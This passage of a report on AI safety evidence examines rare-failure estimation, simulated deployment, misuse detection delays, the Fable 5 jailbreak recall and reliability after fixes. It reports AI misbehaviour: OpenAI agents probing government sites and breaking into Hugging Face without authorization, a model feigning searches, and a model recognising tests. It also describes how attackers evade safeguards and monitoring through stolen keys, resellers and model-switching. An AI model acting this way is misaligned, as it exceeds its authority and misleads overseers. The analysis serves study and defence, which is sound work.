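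Their remedy is to train the model so that its worst failures lie closer to the line. In the password game, this cut the squared forecast error about sixtyfold for passwords not used in training and made leaks much rarer. But the training can also make a model more predictable by making it more dangerous. In one run without a constraint against this, the forecast improved while the highest probability of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. The largest model they trained had eight billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the remedy works for leading systems.

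### Measuring small probabilities cheaply

Jones and colleagues relied on fixed sentences because sampling thousands of answers to every request takes a lot of computation. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce that computation. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from this unsafe version, and correct for the change. If the unsafe version produces a certain harmful answer 100 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as one-hundredth of an answer. The estimates matched those from plain sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to measure probabilities of about one in 10,000. The method needs access to the model's weights, which outside testers of commercial systems rarely have.

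These more efficient measurements show that rewording a question can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase 309 of the harmful questions in 25 ways each, without trying to evade safeguards. For one question, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 was five in a trillion with the original wording and 1.5 in 1,000 with the most dangerous rewording. So a low elicitation probability for one wording is weak evidence that the probability will be low when another user words the same question differently.

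They also used 30% of the rewordings to forecast the worst-case risk in the other 70%, with good results. This was an easy test. They split the rewordings at random, so nearly every question in the larger group also had at least one version in the smaller one. The larger group was also only about twice the size.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often models produce extremely long or repetitive output, using only their answers, and as few as 200 of them. The method starts with random prompts, keeps those with the most severe results, generates variations on them and repeats. If each round keeps the worst tenth, three rounds reach behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 prompts. The prompts are artificial strings of word fragments, so the estimates can be used to compare models but not to predict how often the behaviour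 occurs in real use.

Such comparisons can distinguish between models that score nearly perfectly on ordinary tests. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) finds that estimated failure rates differ by up to a factor of 2.4 among models that all score above 99.9%.

### Forecasts checked against real releases

OpenAI has tested forecasts against what happened after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take anonymised conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. The forecast is the rate of misbehaviour that a grading program finds in these replies. After release, the same program grades the new model's real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents the method as an addition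 to red-teaming.

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. OpenAI's older tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, can be compared with the simulation only on forbidden content, such as sexual material. In those categories, the older tests predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time, compared with 92% for the simulation. For GPT-5.4, however, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model worked about as well overall as the simulation, which was closer in only 11 of 20 categories.

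The worst forecast was for a behaviour in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They trace most of their large errors to differences between the simulation's software and the real product's. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so better engineering could remove much of the problem.

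The simulation also reduces the risk that a model behaves well because it recognises a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real conversations, it labelled at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones.

But this method counts failures without extrapolating, so it will usually miss very rare ones. The study was designed to catch new kinds of misbehaviour only if they made up at least about 0.003% of traffic. A chatbot answering a billion requests a day could show a behaviour just below that threshold nearly 30,000 times. Old conversations also contain only the attacks that people had tried on earlier models.

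### Kinds of failure that nobody has seen

All these forecasts require the tester to know which behaviour to measure. A different approach estimates the chance that the next session will produce a kind of failure nobody has recorded. The statistician I. J. Good published this method in 1953, building on work by Alan Turing. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If 5,000 sessions have produced 100 kinds of failure that occurred once each, the chance that the next session brings a new kind is about 2%.

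*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into an upper bound that a developer can check after every session. An ordinary 95% bound assumes a sample size fixed in advance, so a developer who keeps checking and stops at the first good result will be wrong more than 5% of the time. The new bound stays valid no matter when the developer stops.

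Li and colleagues tested this on about 5,000 recorded sessions with coding agents, whose failures they sorted into 538 kinds. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to bring the upper bound on the chance of a new kind of failure below 10%. When a program graded most sessions and people checked a sample, it took only 896 human checks but 8,943 sessions. By the rule of three, 30 trials without a particular known failure are enough to put a 10% upper bound on its rate. Bounding the chance of a new kind of failure takes far more testing because a system with hundreds of rare ways to fail keeps producing failures that haven't been seen before.

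The bound covers how often new kinds of failure will appear but not how much harm they will do. It also holds only if the developer tests on the same mix of tasks the system will get in use, or knows exactly how the two mixes differ. A developer can sometimes meet this condition for ordinary customers by sampling their past requests, but nobody can know before release what mix attackers will send.

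## What does misuse after release reveal, and how late?

Once a system is in use, attackers send the requests that testers could only guess at, and the developer can learn from the ones that somebody recognises as misuse. Recognising them can take months, because the developer has the logs but most of the damage happens on other people's computers, and the victims rarely know whether an AI system was involved.

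### What a developer can see in its logs

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Constantin's article on its 10 September release, *Anthropic's Claude misuse report* (2026), mentions cases tied to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and says they are not typical. They show what attackers can do with a model but give little idea of how often they do it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) also gives little idea of how common misuse is, because its count of more than 40 networks disrupted since February 2024 includes only those the company caught.

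A developer can sometimes see misuse very early. In an influence operation, people try to sway public opinion while hiding who they are. Social media companies usually notice one once its posts are circulating, but Anthropic may see the people behind it planning the campaign and writing the posts. After the operation goes live, Anthropic can't see it directly and relies on public sources and data from other companies to find out whether anybody read the material. For example, a French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 invented news sites with at least 8,913 articles, and Anthropic found little sign of a real audience.

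Misuse can also appear in the logs under the wrong customer's name. An API key is a code that identifies a customer's software to the developer, so a thief who uses one looks like that customer. In spring 2026 a French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks, and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. The month-long campaign used only stolen keys, and the activist's software switched between them so that its requests blended in with the owners' requests. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

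Sometimes the developer has no stored conversation to examine. Hindustan Times' *Bioweapons research, election meddling and a Yemen-based missile cell* recounts a case from May 2026, in which one of Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made the chikungunya virus more dangerous. Anthropic traced the request to a reseller serving dozens of life scientists in a country where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The reseller hid the content of its traffic by using a service under which Anthropic keeps no customer data. A filter can still block incoming requests on such a service, but investigators cannot read the same users' earlier requests. Anthropic acknowledges it cannot be certain what the research was for.

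This was one reason Anthropic made a disputed change to its terms when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could study jailbreaks. Anthropic now lets eligible customers use the later Fable 5.1 with no retention until a new monitoring system is ready. That system will store the data in infrastructure that the customer controls.

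The number of accounts banned is a poor measure of the number of attackers. The reseller in the chikungunya case returned under new identities within days, and the work continued within weeks. Anthropic has described a network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those it lost. Banning 20,000 accounts might therefore stop one organisation only briefly, even though a single ban might be enough to stop one person for good.

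An attempt may also continue after the log shows a refusal. When Claude refused a request, the same reseller automatically sent it to a competitor's more permissive model. Anthropic's safeguards had worked, but any harm would have been visible only to the competitor. Other misuse never reaches a company that monitors for it. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) describes a program that Russian government hackers used in Ukraine. The program gets commands from a language model while it runs, and anyone can download that model. Google learned of this by examining malicious software, which can reveal uses of AI that no developer's logs contain.

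Even complete logs are hard to interpret. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, scored 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse. One group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, received the highest possible risk score. It had used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to break into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. But it used only 30 of the attack techniques in a standard catalogue, fewer than several low-risk accounts did, so a monitor that counted techniques would not have singled it out. GTG-1002 was unusual because it had built software around the model that let the agent carry out many stages of an attack with little human direction.

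### What people outside the company can see

Outsiders can report weaknesses directly. On 30 June 2026 Anthropic announced a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Such programmes, often called bug bounties when they pay for reports, reach people a developer would not have thought to hire. They miss people who prefer to keep a jailbreak secret, and they usually do not record how many people tried and found nothing.

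Anthropic has drafted a scale for rating these reports, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). The rating depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, and how easily an attacker could obtain the technique and turn it into a working attack. In one hypothetical example, a jailbreak gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would be rated severe if no other tool could find the flaw at the time, but it would score 0 today because every scanner can find it. This approach makes sense for deciding what to repair first, but it makes ratings difficult to compare over time, because the average severity of reports can fall when competitors' models improve, even if the safeguards stay the same.

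A report to a bounty programme also doesn't rule out that someone has exploited the weakness. One of the ShinyHunters attackers claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that they had also broken into and extorted. Anthropic adds that this attacker appeared to collect other people's bounty reports to prepare attacks. In *From bugs to bypasses*, UK AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre examine how far the disclosure practices of conventional software can be applied to AI.

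Customers learn of independent researchers' findings sooner when the researchers publish them than when they report them privately, but an outsider can rarely show what happened inside the system. SecurityWeek reported on a dispute over a hacker's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic could check its records to see which model had written the answers, while readers had to decide whom to believe.

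Victims who know what they have lost usually don't know how the attacker did it, and others may not know there was an attack. Russian-speaking spies who used Claude took over WhatsApp accounts and suppressed the read receipts so the owners would not notice someone copying their conversations. Some users are also wrong about which model they are using. One criminal group sold cheap access to Claude but secretly passed its customers' requests to a different model. If one of those customers complained about something "Claude" had written, the complaint would be evidence about another company's safeguards.

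Even a quick report from a victim can come too late. In one ShinyHunters attack, the intruders went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud system in about three hours. A report the next morning helps protect other companies, but it comes after the victim has lost its data.

Security companies can connect incidents across many victims. In July 2026, Microsoft described how attackers had changed the settings of hotel Wi-Fi systems to deliver malicious software to guests. Two months later, Anthropic reported that the spies in the WhatsApp case had used the same method, and that AI had helped them throughout their operations. Microsoft had studied the theft and Anthropic had seen the attackers' requests to Claude, so neither company could have given the full account alone.

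Journalists and campaigners also uncover misuse. Anthropic found a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic only after a tip from the investigative project All Eyes On Wagner. The account behind it had been producing material for a local radio station every day. This case is more informative about Anthropic's monitoring than one the company found by itself, because it shows something the monitoring had missed.

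Governments can combine secret intelligence with reports from companies, and can order a company to act. But they may be unable or unwilling to show their evidence, as Anthropic complained in June 2026.

### The Fable 5 case

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It used the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Before the launch, testers from the company, the US government, UK AISI and private organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak.

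Researchers at Amazon then found a way around the safeguards meant to stop Fable 5 from identifying software flaws, and their report reached the US government. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* says Amazon "reportedly" caused what followed, and Anthropic later confirmed that the order came after the government learned of the report.

Anthropic received an export control directive at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same day, says the order barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the directive the first known case of the United States using its export control powers in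 this way.

Anthropic complied but disagreed. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern, and the company said it had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. By its account, the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular set of source code and fix any flaws. In the demonstration the company had seen, the model found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said that recalling models on such grounds would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

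The company and the government spent the next two weeks examining the report. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July (also reported in Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). By then Anthropic had trained a new filter to block the technique. According to the law firm Steptoe, Anthropic agreed, as conditions for the return, to look for security flaws in its own models, coordinate future launches with the government and report malicious use.

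Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the evidence more fully than the first statement did. In one case the model had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic says that every other model it tested could write the same code, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. It also says that Fable's filters deliberately block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that Amazon's technique got some of these requests through but didn't give access to the dangerous abilities the filters are meant to block.

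If the comparison with other models is right, the case for calling the jailbreak minor is strong. An attacker gains little from tricking Fable 5 into doing what a freely available model does on request. On Anthropic's own scale, a jailbreak that adds no capability scores zero, however many times it works. But Anthropic ran the comparison, and it drafted the scale soon after the dispute began. The claim that government testers found both the old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong" also comes from Anthropic's summary of their view.

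The government also had reason for caution, because the technique got past a filter on a model with exceptional cyber abilities, and on 12 June nobody could be sure that a variation of it would not unlock those abilities. The finding that led to the recall came within three days of public release, after thousands of hours of testing before release. Anthropic had said at launch that it expected narrow jailbreaks, and Amazon's finding was consistent with that forecast, so it doesn't mean the testers had worked badly. Anthropic's public statements do not say how many attempts Amazon's researchers made, so the success rate cannot be calculated from them.

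### From the act to the public record

Fable 5's problem came to light unusually fast. The table gives the dates of five other cases, one of which did not involve misuse by a person. In that case, the Associated Press reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had probed US government sites during the summer, and an incident in June involved Medicare, the public health insurance programme.

| Case | Who acted | Date of the act | Discovery | Publication | From act to publication |
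|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 espionage campaign | People misusing Claude | By September 2025 | Mid-September 2025 | November 2025 | About two months or more |
| False claims about Moldova's president | People misusing Claude | Before the vote in September 2025 | Stopped between December 2025 and August 2026 | 10 September 2026 | At least 11 months |
| Attacks on European political parties | A person misusing Claude | Spring 2026 | By August 2026 | 10 September 2026 | Three to six months |
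| Chikungunya grant application | Researchers, purpose uncertain | May 2026 | At once, by a filter | 10 September 2026 | About four months |
| Medicare incident | OpenAI's agents, without authorization | June 2026 | By September 2026 | September 2026 | About three months |

The reporting delay depends on who is judging the system. In the chikungunya case, Anthropic knew about the request immediately, while its customers learned of it about four months later. Some of that delay is useful, because investigators need time to trace accounts and warn victims before attackers learn that someone is watching. But a customer deciding in July whether to rely on the model did not have this information.

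Developers seldom publish the dates needed to measure the first part of the delay. In its August 2025 misuse report, Anthropic (2025) says that it banned the accounts behind one criminal operation as soon as it discovered them. This shows how quickly the company reacted, but not how long the operation had already been running.

The delays in the table are also probably shorter than the average across all cases, including those not yet discovered. A report published in September 2026 can include misuse from spring 2026 only if somebody discovered it within about six months. Cases from the same spring that take a year to discover will appear in a later report or not at all. Averaging the delays of published cases therefore leaves out the longest ones, and the bias is worst for recent misuse.

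### Correcting a clean record

If people eventually notice only a share d of failures, and they have noticed none in n requests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/(dn). With ten million requests, the bound is one in 330,000 if people notice a tenth of failures, compared with one in 3.3 million if they notice all of them.

A single value of the detection share d can be misleading, because detection varies between kinds of use. Suppose a developer catches half of the misuse in conversations it can review and none in the 20% of traffic it cannot. If attackers behaved like everyone else, the detection share would be 40%. If 80% of the misuse took place in the traffic the developer cannot review, it would be 10%. Attackers have an incentive to move to that traffic, so the detection share can fall even if the monitoring has not changed.

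Delay requires a separate correction, because some failures that people will eventually notice are still unknown today. Assume that the delays follow an exponential distribution with rate λ. The chance that a failure of age a has come to light is then 1 − e^(−λa). If use has been steady for a time T, failures are equally likely to have any age between 0 and T. Averaging over those ages gives the share already known:

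(1/T) ∫ (1 − e^(−λa)) da = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

If the median delay were 60 days, an invented figure, λ would be ln 2 / 60, or about 0.0116 per day. After seven weeks, λT would be 0.566, and the formula would give 1 − 0.432/0.566, or about 24%.

| Time since release | Share of eventually noticed failures already known |
|---|---|
| 1 week | 4% |
| 30 days | 15% |
| 7 weeks | 24% |
| 90 days | 38% |
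| 180 days | 58% |
| 1 year | 77% |

The share of failures noticed by day 60 is well below half, even though half of all delays are shorter than 60 days. Most of these failures happened less than 60 days ago, so they have had less time to surface. If four failures that people will eventually notice have occurred in the first seven weeks, there is about a one-in-three chance that nobody knows of any of them.

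The two corrections multiply. With ten million requests in seven weeks, a detection share of one-tenth and the same delay, a clean record gives an upper bound of 3 / (0.1 × 0.24 × 10,000,000), or about one in 80,000. This is about 42 times the bound from the rule of three alone.

The delay matters more when use is growing, because a larger share of all failures is then recent. If use grows exponentially at rate g, the share of failures already known can never exceed λ/(λ + g), however long the system has been on sale. A product whose use doubles every 60 days, with the same median delay, will therefore always have more undiscovered failures than known ones, even counting only those that people will eventually notice.

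When reports of misuse take a long time to arrive, the evidence can also be deleted before they do. If the median delay were 60 days, only about 29% of reports would arrive within the 30 days that Anthropic kept Fable 5 customers' data. For the other 71%, the company could not check the original conversation unless it had already had a reason to save it.

Anthropic says that only one case of misuse in its September report involved Fable or Mythos-class models. It was a case of distillation, which means training another model on a system's answers to copy its abilities. This is encouraging, but by the end of August Fable 5 had been public for only about 65 days. With the invented delay, about 30% of the noticeable failures from that period would have come to light by then. The formula also assumes that attackers began at full strength on the first day. If they needed time to learn how the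 model worked, as attackers on conventional software seem to, even less of their eventual misuse would have been visible.

The exponential assumption is convenient but may not fit real delays well. It implies that a failure that has stayed hidden for a year is as likely to surface tomorrow as one that happened yesterday. Real failures probably include some that filters catch within seconds and others that surface only when a victim investigates or a gang member talks. A developer with enough dated cases could replace the formula with measured delays, after correcting for cases that have not surfaced yet.

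### Why more reports may not mean more misuse

A rise in the number of accounts banned for misuse doesn't by itself show that misuse has risen. Suppose a company bans 100 accounts in the first half of a year and 200 in the second. If it caught one in ten misusing accounts both times, their number doubled from 1,000 to 2,000. If its detection rate improved from one in ten to one in five, the number stayed at 1,000. If the rate improved to one in four, the number fell to 800.

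Knowing the number of misusing accounts would still not show whether the safeguards had become weaker, because that depends on the share of attempts that succeed. The number of successes could roughly double because attackers made twice as many attempts against unchanged safeguards. It could also double if they made ten times as many attempts and the safeguards had become much better at stopping the attacks people actually use. Readers can't distinguish these cases from a threat report that contains only successes.

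The same difficulty affects percentages. Guru and colleagues found that the share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from about 33% in the first half of their study to 56% in the second. They take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations, though they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. A change in detection alone could explain the whole rise. The ratio of riskier accounts to low-risk ones rose from about 0.5 to 1.3, which could happen without any change among the attackers if riskier accounts became two and a half times as likely to enter the sample, relative to low-risk ones.

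Their sample makes this harder to rule out. The 832 accounts were only some of those that Anthropic banned, selected because the company knew enough about their activity to classify it. Part of the risk score comes from Anthropic's filters, so updating a filter could also change the scores. Guru and colleagues note that the accounts had shifted from preparing attacks towards working inside victims' networks. This shift supports their interpretation, but they observed it in the same selected accounts. The study is better evidence that such misuse exists, and of what it looks like, than of how fast it is growing.

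### Figures that would help

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) lists "complete denominators" among the things typically missing from developers' accounts of their own products. For misuse, the denominator should include at least the number of requests that safeguards screened in each category of harm, the number they blocked, and the amount of traffic that nobody could review afterwards. The number of blocked requests is an imperfect count of attempted misuse, since it includes innocent users' requests and omits attacks that the filters did not recognise. But if a company published that number for each model, with the dates it changed its filters, readers could rule out some explanations for a rise in reports.

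The regular statistics that exist cover only part of the problem. Anthropic publishes figures on moderation, enforcement and complaints under the European Union's Digital Services Act, but only for certain features of Claude.ai, its chat service. In the study of 832 banned accounts, 80% had misused Claude Code, so even complete figures for the chat service would provide little information about that misuse.

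For each case, a developer could give the dates of the first known misuse, the first alert, the ban and the publication. Twenty or thirty such cases would be enough for a rough estimate of the delay. The developer could also state who found each case, which would help estimate how many it had missed. Suppose its monitoring finds 60 operations in a year and outsiders independently report 20, including 12 that the monitoring had already found. The monitoring therefore caught 60% of the outsiders' cases. If it caught about the same share of the operations that outsiders missed, there were about 100 operations in all, including 32 that neither the developer nor outsiders found.

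Biologists use this method to count animals by catching, marking and releasing them. It works only if the two searches are independent. Large, careless operations are easier for both the developer and outsiders to find, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate of missed cases too low. The 60% would therefore overstate the share of operations detected.

A more direct way is to compare what hired attackers did with what the monitoring recorded. If staff unaware of the test found 30 of 40 realistic but harmless operations, the detection share for operations of that kind would be 75%, with a 95% interval of about 59% to 87%. The operations would need to include methods real attackers have used to hide, such as spreading requests over many accounts or sending them through a reseller. Otherwise, the test would measure how well the company catches attackers who don't try to hide.

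Developers have some reason to keep such figures private, mainly when they are broken down by method. If an attacker learned, for example, that monitoring missed nine in ten operations run through resellers but only two in ten elsewhere, the attacker would use resellers. As part of the settlement over Fable 5, Anthropic promised to notify the government of significant misuse and to share its threat reports before publication. A government body could likewise receive the share of operations detected for each method, check how the company measured it, and publish only the resulting upper bound on the failure rate.

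## Does the evidence survive a fix or a new version?

When a developer learns of a failure, it usually changes the system to prevent a repeat. The evidence collected up to that point then describes a version that nobody uses any more. Suppose skilled attackers spend 3,000 hours on a chatbot and find one universal jailbreak, which the developer then blocks. For the version they attacked, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about one jailbreak per 630 hours of attack, compared with one per 1,000 hours if they had found none.

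An optimistic assessor would now remove the jailbreak from the record, because it no longer works, and claim a bound of one break per 1,000 hours. A more cautious assessor would keep it in the record and claim one per 630 hours. A strict assessor would restart the count, because nobody has attacked the repaired system yet. After another 30 hours of attack without a break, the strict assessor's bound would be one per 10 hours, which is 100 times the optimistic assessor's rate.

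The international standard IEC 61508, for electronic safety equipment, accepts a record of past use only if the system and the conditions of use are identical. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, consider it reasonable to object that this is too strict. A small change can ruin a system's reliability, but it rarely does. The old record is therefore still evidence, but it is hard to decide how much it should count.

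### Repairs that help and repairs that don't

Reliability growth means that failures become rarer as people find and remove flaws. Suppose a system has three flaws, and a million ordinary requests trigger the first 100 times, the second 10 times and the third once. The system fails about once in 9,000 requests, and there is a 90% chance that the first failure comes from the first flaw. If engineers repair that flaw, the system fails about once in 91,000 requests. Repairing the second reduces the rate to one in a million, but it will then take about a million requests before the last flaw causes a failure. Growth therefore slows even if every repair is perfect, as in the command and control system that needed almost twelve times as much testing for a fourfold improvement.

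An attacker whose usual jailbreak stops working will look for another, so successful attacks can become as common as before even if the system has no new flaws.

A fix can also be too narrow. In conventional software, a flaw is often a mistake at one place in the code, and correcting it blocks every input that exploited it. But a jailbreak of a language model works with a range of wordings, and nobody knows the full range. If the developer blocks only the reported wording, the attacker may find another that works within minutes.

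Some repairs create new flaws, and this risk matters more as a system gets better. If a repair has a 1% chance of creating a flaw that users hit once in 10,000 requests, it adds an average of one failure per million requests. That risk is well worth taking to remove a flaw that users hit once in 1,000 requests, but not one that they hit once in ten million, because the repair would then add, on average, ten times as many failures as it prevents.

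A failure is also evidence about the methods used to build the system, and a repair usually leaves those methods unchanged. If testers argued that the filters covered a whole class of requests and a jailbreak in that class succeeded, their argument was faulty and may be faulty in other places. Salako and colleagues warn that an assessment of the repaired system may be too optimistic if it ignores this evidence.

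### Learning from one example of each attack

A developer can measure whether a fix covers more than the reported case. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, November 2024) did this for jailbreaks. Attackers had publicly broken several new defences within hours of their release. The paper suggested that developers rely less on building a defence that withstands every attack and more on noticing new attacks and blocking them quickly.

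Peng and colleagues took six families of known attacks and gave each defence a few successful examples from every family, in the hardest case only one. In a step they call proliferation, a language model then wrote 1,000 imitations per family, aimed at other harmful requests, and the defence learned from these as well. They tested each defence on new attacks from the same families and, to imitate attackers who adjust a blocked method, on altered versions it had not seen.

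The best of five defences was a separate filter, retrained on the examples and imitations, that screened requests before they reached the main model. Averaged over three models, one example from each family of attacks was enough to cut the attacks' success rate by a factor of more than 240, and that of altered versions by a factor of more than 15. The retrained filter refused almost no additional harmless requests.

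Another defence used a language model to write text patterns to block. Given one example per attack family, it reduced the success of similar attacks more than fifteenfold. But it lost much more of its effect on the slightly altered versions, so the first result made the repair look more complete than it was.

Much of the improvement came from the imitations. The retrained filter let through an average of about 12% of all attacks in the test, counting both kinds, when it was trained without them, compared with about 1.3% when it was trained on the full set. Using a more capable model to write the imitations also helped, though not consistently.

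The experiment tested only attacks related to ones the developer had already seen, not a seventh family, and nobody attacked the retrained filter after studying it. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how the defence learns might find ways to exploit it. They also assume the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, even if it cannot do so while the model is answering. In their experiment a grading program did this at once, but real misuse can take months to discover. The approach is also a poor fit for cases where a single answer could do great harm, because the repair comes after the answer.

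Experience since then has supported the method, within these limits. UK AISI kept finding universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 while OpenAI worked to block reported attacks. Blocking known attacks quickly makes them less useful to criminals, but it does not show that attackers are running out of new ones.

### How much of the old record counts

Salako and colleagues connect two versions using φ, the assessor's confidence that the new one is no worse than the old. The assessor can base φ on the history of similar changes, mainly on how often past repairs made a system less reliable.

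The simplest calculation takes the assessor's confidence that the change did not make the system worse, φ, and subtracts their doubt that the old version meets the safety claim, γ. The new version can miss the claim only if the old one missed it or the change made the system worse, so confidence in the new version is at least φ − γ. If the assessor is 97% sure of the old version and 95% sure of the change, confidence in the new version is at least 92% before it has answered any requests.

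A longer example shows what further use adds. Suppose the claim is that the failure rate is below one in a million requests (p). Before any use, the assessor was 90% sure (θ) that the old version failed at most once in 100 million requests (ε). The old version then answered nA requests without a failure, and the new one has so far answered nB. As in the conservative method for self-driving cars, the assessor considers the least favourable prior that fits these beliefs, which contains three possibilities.

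| Possibility | Prior weight | Weight if φ = 95% | Chance of the clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions fail once in 100 million requests | φ + θ − 1 | 85% | e^(−ε(nA + nB)) |
| The old version is nearly perfect, and the new one just misses the claim | 1 − φ | 5% | e^(−p × nB) |
| Both versions just miss the claim | 1 − θ | 10% | e^(−p(nA + nB)) |

To find the confidence in the new version, the assessor multiplies each weight by the chance in the last column and divides the first product by the sum of all three. After three million clean requests on the old version and none on the new one, this gives

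0.85 × e^(−0.03) / (0.85 × e^(−0.03) + 0.05 + 0.10 × e^(−3)) ≈ 93.8%

The old version's record almost rules out the possibility that both versions are bad, but it doesn't reduce the 5% doubt about the change. Only use of the new version can reduce that doubt. The next table repeats the calculation for other values of φ.

| Confidence that the change did no harm (φ) | Confidence in the new version at release | Clean requests it needs to reach 95% |
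|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98.3% | None |
| 95% | 93.8% | 240,000 |
| 90% | 88.1% | 950,000 |
| 80% | 76.8% | 1.8 million |
| 50% | 43.5% | 3.2 million |

If the probability that the change was harmless is 50%, the new version needs slightly more than the three million clean requests that the rule of three requires for a system with no history. At 95%, the old record cuts that testing by more than nine-tenths, but the 95% figure needs its own evidence. If a method has worked n times out of n, the probability that it works next time is estimated as (n + 1)/(n + 2), which reaches 95% only after 18 earlier changes have been shown to be harmless. For very rare failures, showing that even one change was harmless could take millions of requests.

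These formulas apply only if the old version has no recorded failures of the kind in question, so they suit a routine update better than a jailbreak fix. Salako and colleagues leave it to future work to extend them to an old version that has failed.

Evidence gathered before a change can become useless when confidence in the change is weak. Salako and colleagues suppose that a company has tested its self-driving cars in one city and wants to use them in another. The company is 90% sure that the cars meet a strict safety target in each city. If it is only 80% sure that the second city is no harder, that 80% has no effect on the calculation, and neither do the miles driven in the first city. This leaves only the company's prior belief about its cars in the second city. To support a claim of fewer than one fatal accident per 100 million miles with 95% confidence, the cars must then drive at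 least 87 million miles in the second city without a fatal accident. An assessor who ignored the first city would need about 76 million.

Even with strong confidence in the change, a longer failure-free record for the old version can eventually increase the number of clean requests the new version needs. In the chatbot example with φ at 95%, the new version would need about ten million if the old one had answered a billion requests without a failure. A version that fails once in 100 million requests should have failed about ten times by then, so the record is evidence that the old version is nearly perfect, and in the worst case the new version is inadequate exactly when the old one is nearly perfect.

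Salako and colleagues expect readers to find that belief absurd. They advise an assessor who objects to look for evidence that rules it out and to include that evidence in the calculation. A change that only adds an independent safety monitor provides such evidence fairly directly, because any dangerous failure of the new system would also have happened in the old one. The new system is therefore no worse than the old one, however good or bad the old one was. Some doubt remains, because in rare cases an added safety device has itself caused trouble. Salako and Muhammad cite later work that extends these arguments to self-driving cars whose software keeps changing.

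The same method works when the system stays the same but people use it differently. A developer can make a test harder than ordinary use by including more of the requests that tend to cause failures. Suppose attacks cause failures more often than ordinary requests do, and make up half of the test but only 1% of real use. If each kind of request is as likely to cause a failure in real use as in the test, the overall failure rate will be lower in real use. That condition fails for a new kind of attack, because the test contained nothing like it.

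### What a new model inherits

Developers update parts of their products at different times, so a change should affect the assessor's confidence in some parts more than others. Account records remain the most useful after a model upgrade because they are about people. A developer who has learned that a reseller hides its customers, or that a thief has stolen an API key, can use that knowledge just as well with the new model. But a more capable model may attract criminals who had no interest in the old one.

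Developers can also easily rerun a collection of past attacks against a new model, a practice that OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra calls regression testing. A model may pass only because its developer trained it on those attacks, so new attacks are still necessary. Keeping part of the collection out of training would help show whether the model had learned anything more general.

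Incidents can also become tests. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation, the company tested its production safeguards against the attack. It believes that the safeguards it used for customers at the time would have prevented it. The result is evidence about only one sequence of events, but OpenAI can repeat the test on every later version with little effort.

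If a separate filter screens requests, most of its record still applies after the model behind it changes, because it will face many of the same attackers. Less of the record carries over for a filter that screens answers, because a new model may express harmful information in ways the filter has not screened before. Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 included a new filter, which is easier to defend as an improvement than retraining the whole model would have been, but the filter's effect on other attacks still needs testing.

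Observations of how one model behaves, such as its refusal rate, honesty and measured elicitation probabilities, are the least likely to carry over. Further training can change all of these together, and nobody can yet inspect the altered network and certify which behaviors are unchanged.

### Newer models that were worse

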